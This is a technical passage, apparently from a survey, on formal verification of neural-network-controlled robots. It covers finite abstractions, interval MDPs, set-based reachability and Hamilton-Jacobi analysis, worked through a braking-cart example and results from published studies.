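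The link between the two models is a simulation relation. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, define it as a set $Q$ of pairs $(x, s)$ of a real state and an abstract one. Every real state must appear in some pair, and the abstract model must be able to match every real move:

$$(x,s)\in Q \;\text{ and }\; x \to x' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \to s' \;\text{ for some } s' \text{ with } (x',s')\in Q.$$

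With a grid, $(x,s) \in Q$ means that $x$ lies in cell $s$, and step 2 makes the condition true. A trajectory $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ then passes through cells $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ that form a path in the graph. If no path reaches an unsafe cell, no trajectory reaches an unsafe state.

The converse fails. The graph may have a transition from $a$ to $b$ because of one state in $a$, and one from $b$ to $c$ because of a different state in $b$. It then contains the path $a, b, c$ even if no trajectory makes both moves. A counterexample found in the graph can therefore be spurious, so someone has to check it by replaying it on the original loop.

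Cells cause a similar problem for liveness. If a robot needs several steps to cross a cell, the cell has a transition to itself, and the graph contains a run that stays there forever, so the checker cannot prove that the robot eventually leaves. The surveys report that finite abstraction can handle every omega-regular formula. With coarse cells, however, it fails to prove many that are true.

### The cart on a grid

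The model starts when the cart begins to brake, 1.5 m from the wall and moving at up to 2 m/s. Each step lasts 0.25 s. Braking at 1.6 m/s² reduces the speed by 0.4 m/s per step, so with speed bands 0.4 m/s wide the cart drops exactly one band per step. A step that starts at speed $v \ge 0.4$ m/s covers $0.25v - 0.05$ metres. Dividing the distance into 0.25 m intervals gives 6 × 5 = 30 cells, and 0.05 m intervals give 150. Each cell includes its upper edges but not its lower ones.

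The run ends when the cart stops. Without this rule, a stopped cart would be in the same speed band, the lowest, as carts moving at 0.4 m/s, so in the model it could move 5 cm closer to the wall at every step until it hit it.

The table shows the path that comes closest to the wall. The cart only moves towards the wall, so in each step it is closest at the end.

| Step | Speed at its start (m/s) | Longest travel (m) | Actual distance after it, from 2 m/s (m) | Nearest cell, 0.25 m grid | Nearest cell, 0.05 m grid |
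|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.50 | 1.25–1.50 | 1.45–1.50 |
| 1 | 1.6–2.0 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.75–1.00 | 1.00–1.05 |
| 2 | 1.2–1.6 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.65–0.70 |
| 3 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0–0.25 | 0.40–0.45 |
| 4 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Crash | 0.25–0.30 |
| 5 | 0–0.4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | – | 0.20–0.25 |

The 30-cell model allows a crash that cannot actually happen. It records which cell the cart is in but not where in the cell, so each step is calculated from the worst position. In the starting cell alone, this underestimates the distance by 25 cm. After the first step the distance is certainly above 0.80 m, but the cell extends down to 0.75 m, so the next step is calculated from 0.75 m. By the fourth step, the total underestimate is 45 cm.

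The 150-cell model proves that $d$ stays above 0.20 m. It loses only the 5 cm of the starting cell, which is partly luck, because every travel distance in the table happens to be a multiple of 0.05 m. With cells 0.06 m wide, the model loses a little more at every step and proves only that $d$ stays above 0.06 m.

The cart has two state variables, whereas a standard quadrotor model has 12, for position, orientation and their rates of change. Dividing each of the 12 into 30 intervals gives $30^{12}$, or about $5 \times 10^{17}$, cells. Storing one byte per cell would take about 530 petabytes, not counting the transitions.

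### A robot steered by a laser scanner

Working out the transitions is also hard with a neural network in the loop. Sun and colleagues did this for the laser-guided robot mentioned earlier, which has linear dynamics and a ReLU network. The robot moves among polygonal obstacles, and its LiDAR keeps a fixed heading.

Their main idea is to partition the state space to suit the sensor. They draw lines backwards from every obstacle corner along each beam direction. Within a region bounded by these lines, each beam always hits the same obstacle edge, so the scanner reading is an affine function of position (linear plus a constant). They divide the remaining state variables, such as speed, with an ordinary grid.

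The algorithm starts with a transition from every cell to every other and removes those it can prove impossible. Whether any state in cell $s$ can move into cell $s'$ depends on which ReLUs are active. A Boolean solver proposes an on-off pattern for the ReLUs, and a convex solver tests whether some position in the cell produces both that pattern and the move. If no position does, the convex solver returns a small set of conflicting constraints, which rules out many other patterns. Much of this work doesn't depend on the target cell, so the algorithm does it in advance for each region. In one region, a network with 32 neurons had only 11 feasible patterns out of about 4.3 billion.

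Partitioning was fast. A workspace with 12 corners and 298 beams gave 142,487 regions in 87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Analysing the network took much longer, and depth mattered more than size:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Advance analysis of one region | One transition check after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 43 s | 7 s |
| 1 | 702 | 2.4 hours | Not reported |
| 2 | 102 | 4.9 minutes | 11 s |
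| 2 | 182 | 3.5 hours | 3.2 minutes |
| 3 | 62 | 3.5 hours | 59 s |

Without the advance analysis, all but three of the 17 networks in the transition test ran past the one-hour limit.

These times are for separate steps, and the paper reports no complete run. For a two-layer network with 82 neurons, the advance analysis took between 54 and 216 seconds per region. At 100 seconds each, 142,487 regions would take more than five months on one machine, not counting transition checks. The study showed that one can build a sound finite model around a network and a realistic sensor, but its timings do not suggest that the method was practical for a full-size scanner.

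### How many cells a model needs

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat an abstraction as lossy compression and prove that there is a limit to how well finite abstractions scale. The numbers above could reflect this limit or poorly chosen grids.

Suppose the state has $n$ dimensions, the abstraction has $N$ cells, and trajectories are $l$ states long. For any start in cell $i$, the abstraction returns the same set $\Omega_i$, which contains every state sequence allowed by the abstraction's paths from that cell. The abstraction therefore represents infinitely many trajectories with only $N$ sets. The error for one start is the largest squared distance between the true trajectory and any member of $\Omega_i$, divided by $l$. Let $D$ be the average error over random starts.

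In a simplified version of the proof, let $r_i$ be the radius of the smallest ball that contains $\Omega_i$. The true trajectory lies in $\Omega_i$, so some member of $\Omega_i$ is at least $r_i$ away from it, and the error is at least $r_i^2/l$.

The start determines the whole trajectory, so the trajectories form an $n$-dimensional surface however long they are. A ball of radius $r$ can contain at most $c\,r^n$ of that surface, for some constant $c$. If the density of trajectories on the surface never exceeds $p_{\max}$, the share $p_i$ of starts that fall in cell $i$ satisfies $p_i \leq c\,p_{\max}\,r_i^n$. A cell with many starts therefore needs a large ball. Averaging over the cells gives

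$$D \;\geq\; \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i r_i^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{l}\,(c\,p_{\max})^{-2/n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,1+2/n} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{l}\,(c\,p_{\max}N)^{-2/n}.$$

The last step holds because the sum is smallest when all cells are equally likely. Solving for $N$, with $\varepsilon = \sqrt{D}$ as the root-mean-square error, gives

$$N \;\geq\; C\,\varepsilon^{-n}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{c\,p_{\max}\,l^{\,n/2}}.$$

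The full theorem adds a term from Shannon's theory of compression, which improves the constant but does not change the exponent. Halving the error multiplies the minimum number of cells by $2^n$, which is 4 for the cart and 4,096 for the quadrotor. The constant depends on the system, and systems whose trajectories spread apart quickly need more cells.

For one simple chaotic system, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer could compute the best achievable $D$ exactly, and it was only twice the bound. For a three-dimensional nonlinear system, they built uniform grids of 1,000 to a million cells, and $D$ was roughly 100 times the bound. In three dimensions, a factor of 100 in $D$ corresponds to a factor of 1,000 in cells. Far smaller abstractions of that system may exist, or the bound may be loose for it, and the experiment does not show which.

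The theorem covers deterministic systems without inputs. It applies to a noise-free control loop with a fixed policy if the loop's dynamics are piecewise smooth, which they can be even when the policy is a ReLU network. It does not cover random disturbances or the problem of choosing actions.

It also concerns average accuracy over all starts, and proving one property can take much less. While the cart brakes at 1.6 m/s², the quantity $d - v^2/3.2$ stays constant. One cell can hold all states where this quantity is at least 0.25 m, and a second cell can hold the rest. The first cell leads only to itself and contains every start up to 2 m/s, so two cells prove that $d$ never drops below 0.25 m, a better result than 150 grid cells gave. This model is nearly useless for describing the cart's motion. Finding such a boundary takes insight into the dynamics, and the same idea underlies barrier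 functions.

Long horizons can also weaken the limit. If every trajectory converges quickly to a resting point, the cells can be nested rings around that point. Early errors average out over a long enough run, and the number of rings needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the dimension.

### Noise and interval probabilities

When a disturbance is random, a state has many possible successors. A plain graph does not record how likely each one is, so a one-in-a-million gust counts as much as an everyday one. For each cell $s$, action $a$ and successor cell $s'$, an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) stores a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The bounds must cover every state in $s$, because these states have different probabilities of reaching $s'$.

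At every step, an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose that from some cell the cart crashes with probability 0 to 0.1, moves to a near cell with probability 0.2 to 0.6, and moves to a far cell with probability 0.5 to 0.9. Its chance of stopping safely is 0.8 from the near cell and 1 from the far cell. The adversary first gives each outcome its lower bound, for a total of 0.7. It then assigns the remaining 0.3 to the worst outcomes, 0.1 to the crash and 0.2 to the near cell. The guaranteed chance of stopping safely is therefore $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.82$. The most favorable probabilities would give 0.96.

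For a task such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, one repeats this calculation over all cells:

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \gamma(s')\,p_k(s').$$

Here $\Gamma(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that fit the intervals, and $p_k(s)$ is the guaranteed chance of success within $k$ steps. Taking the maximum over actions gives a policy. To check a fixed policy, one leaves out the maximum. The result holds for the original system if, for every state in every cell, the true transition probabilities lie inside the intervals.

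Interval MDPs also allow behaviour that the system cannot produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells and noise split into five equally likely parts. Noise from part $i$ always moves the system into cell $i$ or cell $i+1$. No single cell is certain to receive any of the five parts, so every lower bound is zero. The interval MDP therefore allows a distribution that gives cells 5 and 6 zero probability, although noise from the fifth part always moves the system into one of them.

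Their remedy is a set-valued MDP, which stores the probability of each part of the noise and the set of cells that part can lead to. The adversary may only choose a cell from that set. They prove that its bounds are at least as tight as those of an interval MDP on the same partition. In a temperature-control benchmark with four rooms, 20,737 cells and a fixed controller, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on success fell from 0.150 to 0.021, though the calculation took 6.8 minutes instead of 1.1. For a three-dimensional unicycle (a wheeled robot that steers and drives) with 27,001 cells, the average guaranteed chance of success rose from 48% to 71%. Simulated runs succeeded about 90% of the time, so the guarantee was still quite conservative.

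### Models built from data

The intervals can also be computed from recorded transitions when no model of the dynamics is available. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) assume only a known limit on how fast the next state can change with the current state and action, and noise that affects each coordinate independently. They enlarge each observed next state into a box that covers every state reachable from anywhere in the cell under the same noise. They then count how many boxes fall inside or touch each grid interval, and use the counts to compute bounds that hold jointly with 95% confidence.

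Independent noise makes it possible to factor the model by storing probability bounds for each coordinate separately instead of for every combination. With $\kappa$ intervals per coordinate and $n$ coordinates, this divides the number of stored bounds by $\kappa^{n-1}/n$. For a planar robot with $n = 4$ and $\kappa = 30$, the formula gives 6,750. The measured saving was only about 24-fold, from 80 GB to 3.4 GB, because both versions skip empty entries. The factored model, with 810,000 cells, still fit on a laptop, where the unfactored version ran out of memory.

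Factoring also tightened the guarantees, because there are fewer probabilities to estimate from the same data. The table shows the guaranteed chance of success.

| System | Cells | Samples per cell and action | Unfactored | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 810,000 | 1,000 | Out of memory | 50.2% |
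| Planar robot | 810,000 | 25,000 | Out of memory | 86.8% |

The planar robot has nine actions, so the last row used about 180 billion samples. At one second per step, a single physical robot would need almost 5,800 years to collect them, so in practice this "data-driven" method relies on a simulator.

The method also designs its own policy, which applies one fixed action throughout each cell, instead of checking a trained network. One could treat the network as part of the unknown dynamics, but the assumed limit on how fast the next state changes would then have to cover the network too.

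Estimating probabilities from data also restricts which formulas are worth checking. A finite sample never proves that a transition is impossible, so Nazeri and colleagues always get an upper bound above zero on its probability, and they note that this makes some omega-regular requirements trivial. For example, if the model allows even a tiny crash probability at every step, the adversary can choose that probability each time, and the guaranteed probability of never crashing over an infinite run is zero. In their benchmarks, the robot has to reach a goal, which avoids the problem.

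Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that the method for checking an LTL formula depends on whether any possible transition has a lower probability bound of zero. If none does, the adversary cannot remove any transitions, and the check reduces to the standard analysis of an ordinary MDP. If some do, the adversary can change which cells are connected, and the problem becomes a game that requires a more restricted kind of automaton. The most direct way of writing out this game can also make it exponentially larger than the interval MDP.

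### Plans that are finite from the start

A robot's high-level plan often refers to a map with a few dozen places, so it needs no grid. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans for steps they leave out. For example, a language-model planner may output only "go to the hall". A monitor that checks only the plan's text accepts this even if the route goes through the closed construction area, because the text doesn't mention that area.

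GARV, short for Graph-Aware Refinement and Verification, takes a map, a plan, a safety rule and an "action contract" that lists the routes each action may take. It explores triples of the robot's place, the state of a monitor for the rule, and the position in the plan. With 100 places, two monitor states and a five-action plan, there are at most 1,200 triples. If no reachable triple breaks the rule, GARV certifies the plan. Otherwise it returns a route that breaks the rule or, if the navigation software can be made to follow it, the shortest safe route.

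In 28 hand-built cases, GARV found all 12 hidden hazards and classified the 16 control cases correctly. Another 14 cases used plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, and rules from RoboGuard, a system that writes safety rules for a given scene. Two of these contained hidden hazards, and five gave no verdict because of action-format errors. GARV's results matched exhaustive enumeration in all 160 comparisons on small graphs.

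In another 90 tests, a forbidden area lay on the shortest route. GARV found a safe detour in 72 and correctly reported in the other 18 that none existed within the length limit. Deleting the forbidden area from the map gave the same answers in all 90. The fuller search is worthwhile for rules that depend on history, such as "stay out of the laboratory until you have passed the checkpoint".

All the tests ran offline on fixed maps, without a physical robot. The certificate holds only if the action contract lists every route the robot might take. The contract thus serves the same purpose as the simulation relation, but Das and colleagues assume that the contract is complete, whereas Sun and colleagues derive their relation from the robot's dynamics and the network's weights.

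## Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis uses a set that moves with the robot instead of the fixed cells of a finite model. A finite model records only which cell the robot is in, so information about where the robot was within its cell is lost at every step.

Reachability analysis covers two kinds of result. Forward set propagation encloses every trajectory that one fixed policy can produce from a given set of starting states. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis usually does not fix the policy, and finds the states from which some choice of actions keeps the robot safe against the worst disturbance within stated bounds. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can classify a state as safe even though the robot's own policy crashes from it, so neither result can replace the other.

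### Forward and backward sets

The forward reachable set at step $k$ contains every state that trajectories from the starting set can occupy at that step. A policy is safe up to a horizon if none of the forward reachable sets up to that horizon overlaps the unsafe region. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the closed-loop system enters the unsafe region at a given time, and the backward reachable tube is the union of these sets over all times up to the horizon. Manganaris and colleagues explain that forward sets are suited to checking one chosen starting set, while backward sets show more generally which states are guaranteed to be safe starting points.

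The cart starts braking 1.5 m from the wall. At that distance, the backward tube for its policy contains every speed above 2.19 m/s. A forward analysis of speeds between 1 and 2 m/s can confirm that those starting speeds are safe, but it doesn't find the 2.19 m/s limit.

### One step of set propagation

Suppose the set $\widehat{R}_k$ contains every state that the loop can be in at step $k$. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write the next step as

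$$\widehat{R}_{k+1} = q_k(\widehat{R}_k) \oplus E_k \;\supseteq\; \Phi(\widehat{R}_k).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the exact one-step map of the loop, including the policy. The function $q_k$ is a simpler approximation of $\Phi$ on the current set, and $E_k$ contains every possible approximation error. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding each member of one set to each member of the other. If $\widehat{R}_k$ contains all the real states at step $k$, then $\widehat{R}_{k+1}$ contains all those at step $k+1$, so by induction the sets stay sound for as long as the calculation runs. If all the sets avoid the unsafe region, the verdict is "proven", and otherwise it is "unknown".

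With a neural policy, each step has two halves. The first half passes the set through the network, layer by layer. Linear layers are easy, because most set representations can be multiplied by a matrix exactly. Activation layers are harder. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing the exact output set of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so they enclose each activation between two parallel lines. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the line through the two endpoints has slope 3/4, which gives

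$$0.75z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; 0.75z + 0.75.$$

The output is therefore within 0.375 of $0.75z + 0.375$. This bound is looser than the plain range of 0 to 3 in that it allows negative outputs, but it also shows that the output rises with the input, information needed for the second half of the step.

The second half passes the states and actions together through the dynamics. Take a variant of the cart whose network brakes at 0.8 times the current speed and holds that braking for 0.25 s. Its speed is between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s, and the network analysis bounds the braking to within 0.04 m/s². We can write the speed as $v = 2 + 0.2\beta_1$ and the braking as $1.6 + 0.16\beta_1 + 0.04\beta_2$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ can be anything between −1 and 1. The next speed is

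$$v' = v - 0.25 \times \text{braking} = 1.6 + 0.16\beta_1 - 0.01\beta_2,$$

so it lies between 1.43 and 1.77 m/s. The true range is 1.44 to 1.76.

If the tool keeps only the two ranges, 1.8 to 2.2 for the speed and 1.40 to 1.80 for the braking, it has to allow for a fast cart that brakes weakly and a slow one that brakes hard, although neither exists. It then computes a new speed range of 1.35 to 1.85 m/s, which is wider than the starting range, while the true range shrank. Even with an exact bound on the network, the computed range would grow by a fifth at every step. After ten steps it would be 2.5 m/s wide, when the true range is 0.04 m/s wide.

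### Boxes, zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Set representations differ mainly in how much they remember about such dependencies.

| Representation | What it stores | Effect of a ReLU whose input may have either sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | A lower and an upper bound for each coordinate | Exact range, but no link to the input | Forgets how coordinates depend on each other |
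| Zonotope | A centre plus a sum of vectors, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1 | A band between two parallel lines | Always symmetric, and gains a vector with each such neuron |
| Star set | A centre plus scaled vectors, with linear constraints on the factors | A triangle, or an exact result if the set splits in two | Finding a bound takes a linear program, and splits multiply |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval | A poor fit near the kink | Polynomials can fit badly over wide sets |

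The calculation with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ used a zonotope. A star set can approximate the ReLU more tightly because its constraints can exclude some points that the ReLU cannot produce. For inputs between −1 and 3, the zonotope's band has an area of 3 in the plane of inputs and outputs. A star set can instead use the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph, which has an area of 1.5 and allows no negative outputs. Splitting the star set into one part with negative inputs and one with positive inputs makes the result exact, but doing this for 20 such neurons may produce about a million stars.

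Taylor models can represent curved sets, which the other three representations cannot do without splitting the set. They suit robots because positions and angles often depend smoothly on the initial state. Polynomial zonotopes combine zonotopes with Taylor models by allowing products and powers of the scaling factors.

Early tools for neural policies joined a network analyser to an existing tool for physical systems. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the first ones lost much of their accuracy when they passed a box (a range for each variable) from one to the other. Verisig avoided this handover by rewriting sigmoid networks as differential equations. Sherlock and ReachNN approximated the network with a polynomial, which can be combined with the robot's model.

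Today's tools mix representations. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on an annual tool competition (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network, while JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physics. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, and splits the starting set when the result is too loose. The tool immrax propagates intervals or polytopes and runs on a graphics processor.

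The benchmarks in that report are small by the standards of robot learning. The cruise-control benchmark has six state variables, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, and a horizon of five seconds. In the unicycle benchmark, the vehicle starts in a square 0.05 units wide, about ten units from its goal. The usual way to cover a larger set of initial states is to split it into smaller sets, but dividing each of six state variables into ten intervals already gives a million separate problems.

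### How errors compound

Enclosure errors compound because each step also propagates the unreachable states that earlier steps added to the set. The simplest form is the wrapping effect. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square by 45° at each step and the tool encloses the result in an axis-aligned box. Each new box is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. A zonotope avoids this error because it can represent the rotated square exactly.

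Nonlinear functions add a feedback loop, in which a wider set makes the approximation worse, which widens the set further. Xie and Alanwar trace part of this to Taylor expansions. A Taylor polynomial describes a function near one point, and adding terms helps only within a certain distance of that point. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ expanded at zero, that distance is 0.2. On the interval from −1 to 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure was 30 million times wider than the function's true range. A Chebyshev polynomial, fitted to the whole interval, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Sigmoid functions have a similar limit, and the steeper the sigmoid, the narrower the set that a Taylor expansion can handle.

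In a simulated loop whose damping switches smoothly between two levels, the two methods' sets differed modestly in size at first, but the Taylor-based set was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev-based one at step 17, 7.8 times at step 20 and 30 times at step 21. The Taylor calculation then broke down, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps and proved the specification. Xie and Alanwar chose a starting set between the limits of the two methods, so this example shows the contrast at its strongest. Across their loops with neural controllers, Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 certified starting sets between 5% and 67% wider than the Taylor version did. Most of the remaining looseness came from the set representation that both versions shared.

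The length of the time step also matters, because a robot moves continuously and the analysis must cover the moments between steps. The crudest sound method for the cart assumes that throughout each step the cart travels at the highest speed it reaches in that step. The table starts when the cart begins to brake, 1.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s.

| Step length (s) | Steps until the cart stops | Assumed travel (m) | Lower bound on final distance (m) |
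|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 2 | 1.875 | −0.375 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 1.375 | 0.125 |
| True value | – | 1.25 | 0.25 |

With the longest step, the tool cannot rule out a crash. With the middle step, it proves the requirement with no margin. For the 2 m/s start, the lost distance in metres equals the step length in seconds, so halving the step halves the lost distance. The same calculation covers every slower start, because those carts never move faster than the one that started at 2 m/s.

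Shorter steps can add error, because some errors, such as wrapping, occur at every step. A more accurate formula for the motion can help more. Under constant braking, position is a quadratic function of time, so a Taylor model of degree two gives the true 0.25 m in a single step.

### Training a policy on whole sets

Ordinary training does not optimize a network to be easy to enclose, so Wendl and colleagues build set propagation into reinforcement learning. Their method uses one network, the actor, as the policy and a second, the critic, to estimate future reward. During training, they replace each observed state with a zonotope of all states within $\varepsilon$ of it in every coordinate. They pass this zonotope through the actor to get a set of possible actions, and the robot carries out the action at the centre of that set.

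The training objective has two parts. One raises the critic's estimate for the central action, as usual, and the other penalises the logarithm of the action set's width, which pulls the set's edges towards its centre. In a second version, the sets also pass through the critic.

Wendl and colleagues tested actors with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons on two quadrotor models, a pendulum and a navigation task. They could verify the resulting policies for sensor errors up to nine times larger than with other training methods. On the navigation task, the new policy was also much quicker to verify:

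| Tool | Ordinary policy (s) | Set-trained policy (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 20.7 |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 |

The results from the other three tools, some of which use quite different sets, make it unlikely that CORA's speed-up only reflects the network adapting to the enclosure method CORA used in training. The penalty shrinks both the true set of actions and the excess that the enclosure adds, and any sound tool benefits from a smaller true set.

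Training against adversarial examples, the more common approach, made policies more robust to the attack used in training, but their verified worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary policies.

For the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 4.4 s instead of 2.4 s, or 12.4 s when the sets also passed through the critic. The policies can also be overcautious, and one quadrotor reached its goal more slowly. No available tool could handle the dynamics of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the only evidence of robustness in that case is that attacks failed.

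### Checks based on sensitivity

Simulations can replace set propagation if one knows how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart. The cart's smallest distance to the wall is $1.5 - v^2/3.2$, where $v$ is the starting speed. For starting speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, this distance changes by at most 1.25 m for each 1 m/s change in speed.

Six simulations, at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 m/s, are then enough for a proof. Every speed in the range is within 0.1 m/s of a simulated one, so its smallest distance can be at most 0.125 m below the simulated result. The smallest distance in any of the six simulations is 0.25 m, so the distance is at least 0.125 m for every starting speed in the range.

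The method needs no formula for the network, only the bound on drift, which is called a Lipschitz constant. If this bound is estimated, it can be too low. For the cart, the largest slope between neighbouring simulations is 1.19, slightly below the true maximum of 1.25, because samples can miss the steepest place. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method by Hashemi and colleagues that estimates the constant for the robustness of a whole STL formula and uses it to certify the starting states between dense samples. This certification is sound only if the estimate is not too low. The number of samples also grows quickly with dimension, and six values for each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables would require about two billion simulations.

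Sensitivity analysis can also tighten the sets that a propagation tool computes. The survey describes another variant, in which Salamati and colleagues combine a partly known model with recorded trajectories and use Bayesian inference to estimate the probability that the system satisfies an STL formula.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis treats safety as a game. One player chooses the robot's actions and tries to stay out of the unsafe region, and the other chooses the disturbances and tries to force the robot in. Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance from state $x$ to the unsafe region, positive outside and zero or negative inside. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define the value of a state at time $t$ as

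$$V(x,t) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\; \min_{w(\cdot)}\; \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(x(\tau)),$$

where $u$ is the action, $w$ the disturbance and $T$ the horizon. The value is the closest approach to the unsafe region when both sides play their best. If it is positive, some way of acting keeps the robot safe. The states with a value of zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which no policy can guarantee safety.

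To find the value, consider a short interval $\delta$. The closest approach from now on is either the present distance or the closest approach from wherever the robot is after $\delta$:

$$V(x,t) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_u \min_w V\big(x + \delta f(x,u,w),\, t+\delta\big) \Big\}.$$

As $\delta$ goes to zero, this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w),\;\; l(x) - V(x,t) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

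The term $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes as the robot moves, and $\max_u \min_w$ means that each player chooses its best move at that instant. A solver starts at the horizon, where the value equals $l$, and works backwards in time.

The cart is simple enough to solve by hand. Its actions are decelerations $a$ between 0 and 2 m/s², there is no disturbance, and $l$ is the distance $d$. Full braking needs $v^2/4$ metres, so with a horizon long enough for the cart to stop, the value is

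$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

This formula satisfies the equation. As the cart moves, the value changes at the rate $-v + av/2$, which reaches its maximum of zero at $a = 2$. The second term, $l - V$, is $v^2/4$, which is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as required.

When the cart starts braking at 2.2 m/s, the value is 0.29 m. The cart still crashes because its policy brakes at only 1.6 m/s², which lowers the value by 0.2 m for every metre travelled. The value reaches zero when the cart is 5 cm from the wall and moving at 0.45 m/s. Until then, full braking would prevent the crash, which is why safety filters use value functions to decide when to step in. At 1.5 m from the wall, the policy crashes from any speed above 2.19 m/s, although full braking would prevent a crash at speeds up to 2.45 m/s.

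A disturbance shrinks the safe region. If a slippery floor can reduce braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the worst-case braking is 1.5 m/s², and the value becomes $d - v^2/3$. At 2.2 m/s this is −0.11 m, so no policy can guarantee that the cart stops in time.

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) applies the same mathematics to reaching a goal. The set is then the goal, such as a landing pad, the players swap roles, and the tube contains the states from which the robot can reach the pad in time.

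### Solving the game for a fixed policy

The equation can also verify a particular network. The policy's output replaces the choice of action, so only the adversary still makes choices. For the cart while it brakes, this gives $d - v^2/3.2$, and the policy crashes if this value is negative.

Lin and colleagues do this for policies that act on inaccurate estimates of the state. The adversary controls the estimation error as well as any disturbance. Finding the worst error for a neural network is hard, so they use a network verifier, α,β-CROWN, to bound the actions the network might take at each state. They then let the adversary pick any action within those bounds, which can only make the unsafe set larger.

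They compared the method with NNV, a set-propagation tool, on a simulated rover with an obstacle in its path. Both computed the backward tube of the same ReLU network, which had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The volumes combine two position coordinates and a heading.

| Horizon (s) | NNV tube (m²·rad) | Hamilton-Jacobi tube (m²·rad) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 27 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
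| 1.5 | 162 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 261 | 83 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 365 | 115 | 3.2 |

The ratio grows because of the wrapping effect. NNV passed star sets through the network, but at each time step it enclosed the result in a box, which discards much of the information the star sets had preserved. The comparison therefore applies only to this standard procedure, and a pipeline without the boxes might do better. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, while NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

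In a second case, the network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and a simple formula computed the steering. Lin and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if the estimation errors are no larger than those in 99.68% of the test images. When they widened the bounds to cover 99.7%, the proof failed, and the analysis produced a sequence of errors that would steer the aircraft off the runway. They then found other steering gains that were safe with the wider bounds.

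Random testing was much less effective at finding such sequences. For a different rover controller, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from every grid point. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the game identified, because random errors rarely occur in the most harmful order.

### The cost of grids

A classical solver stores the value at every point of a grid. The aircraft's grid had 101 points along each of three state variables, about a million in total, and one solution took at most two seconds. The rover's grid covered three state variables and time, and had 100 million points. Solving the equation took 20 seconds, and bounding the network at every point took half an hour.

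The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in finite abstractions. At 100 points per variable, a grid over six variables has a trillion points and takes four terabytes of memory at four bytes per value.

A grid solution also has a small numerical error. The solution converges to the true value as the grid gets finer, but an ordinary solver doesn't give proven bounds on the error. A state can therefore be called safe only if its computed value is above zero by some margin.

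### Learning the value function

Neural networks can represent the value function without a grid, and researchers train them in two ways. One resembles reinforcement learning. Manganaris and colleagues trace it to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019, who update the value of a state from a simulated move to the next state $x'$. Without a disturbance, the update is

$$V(x) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_u V(x') \Big\}.$$

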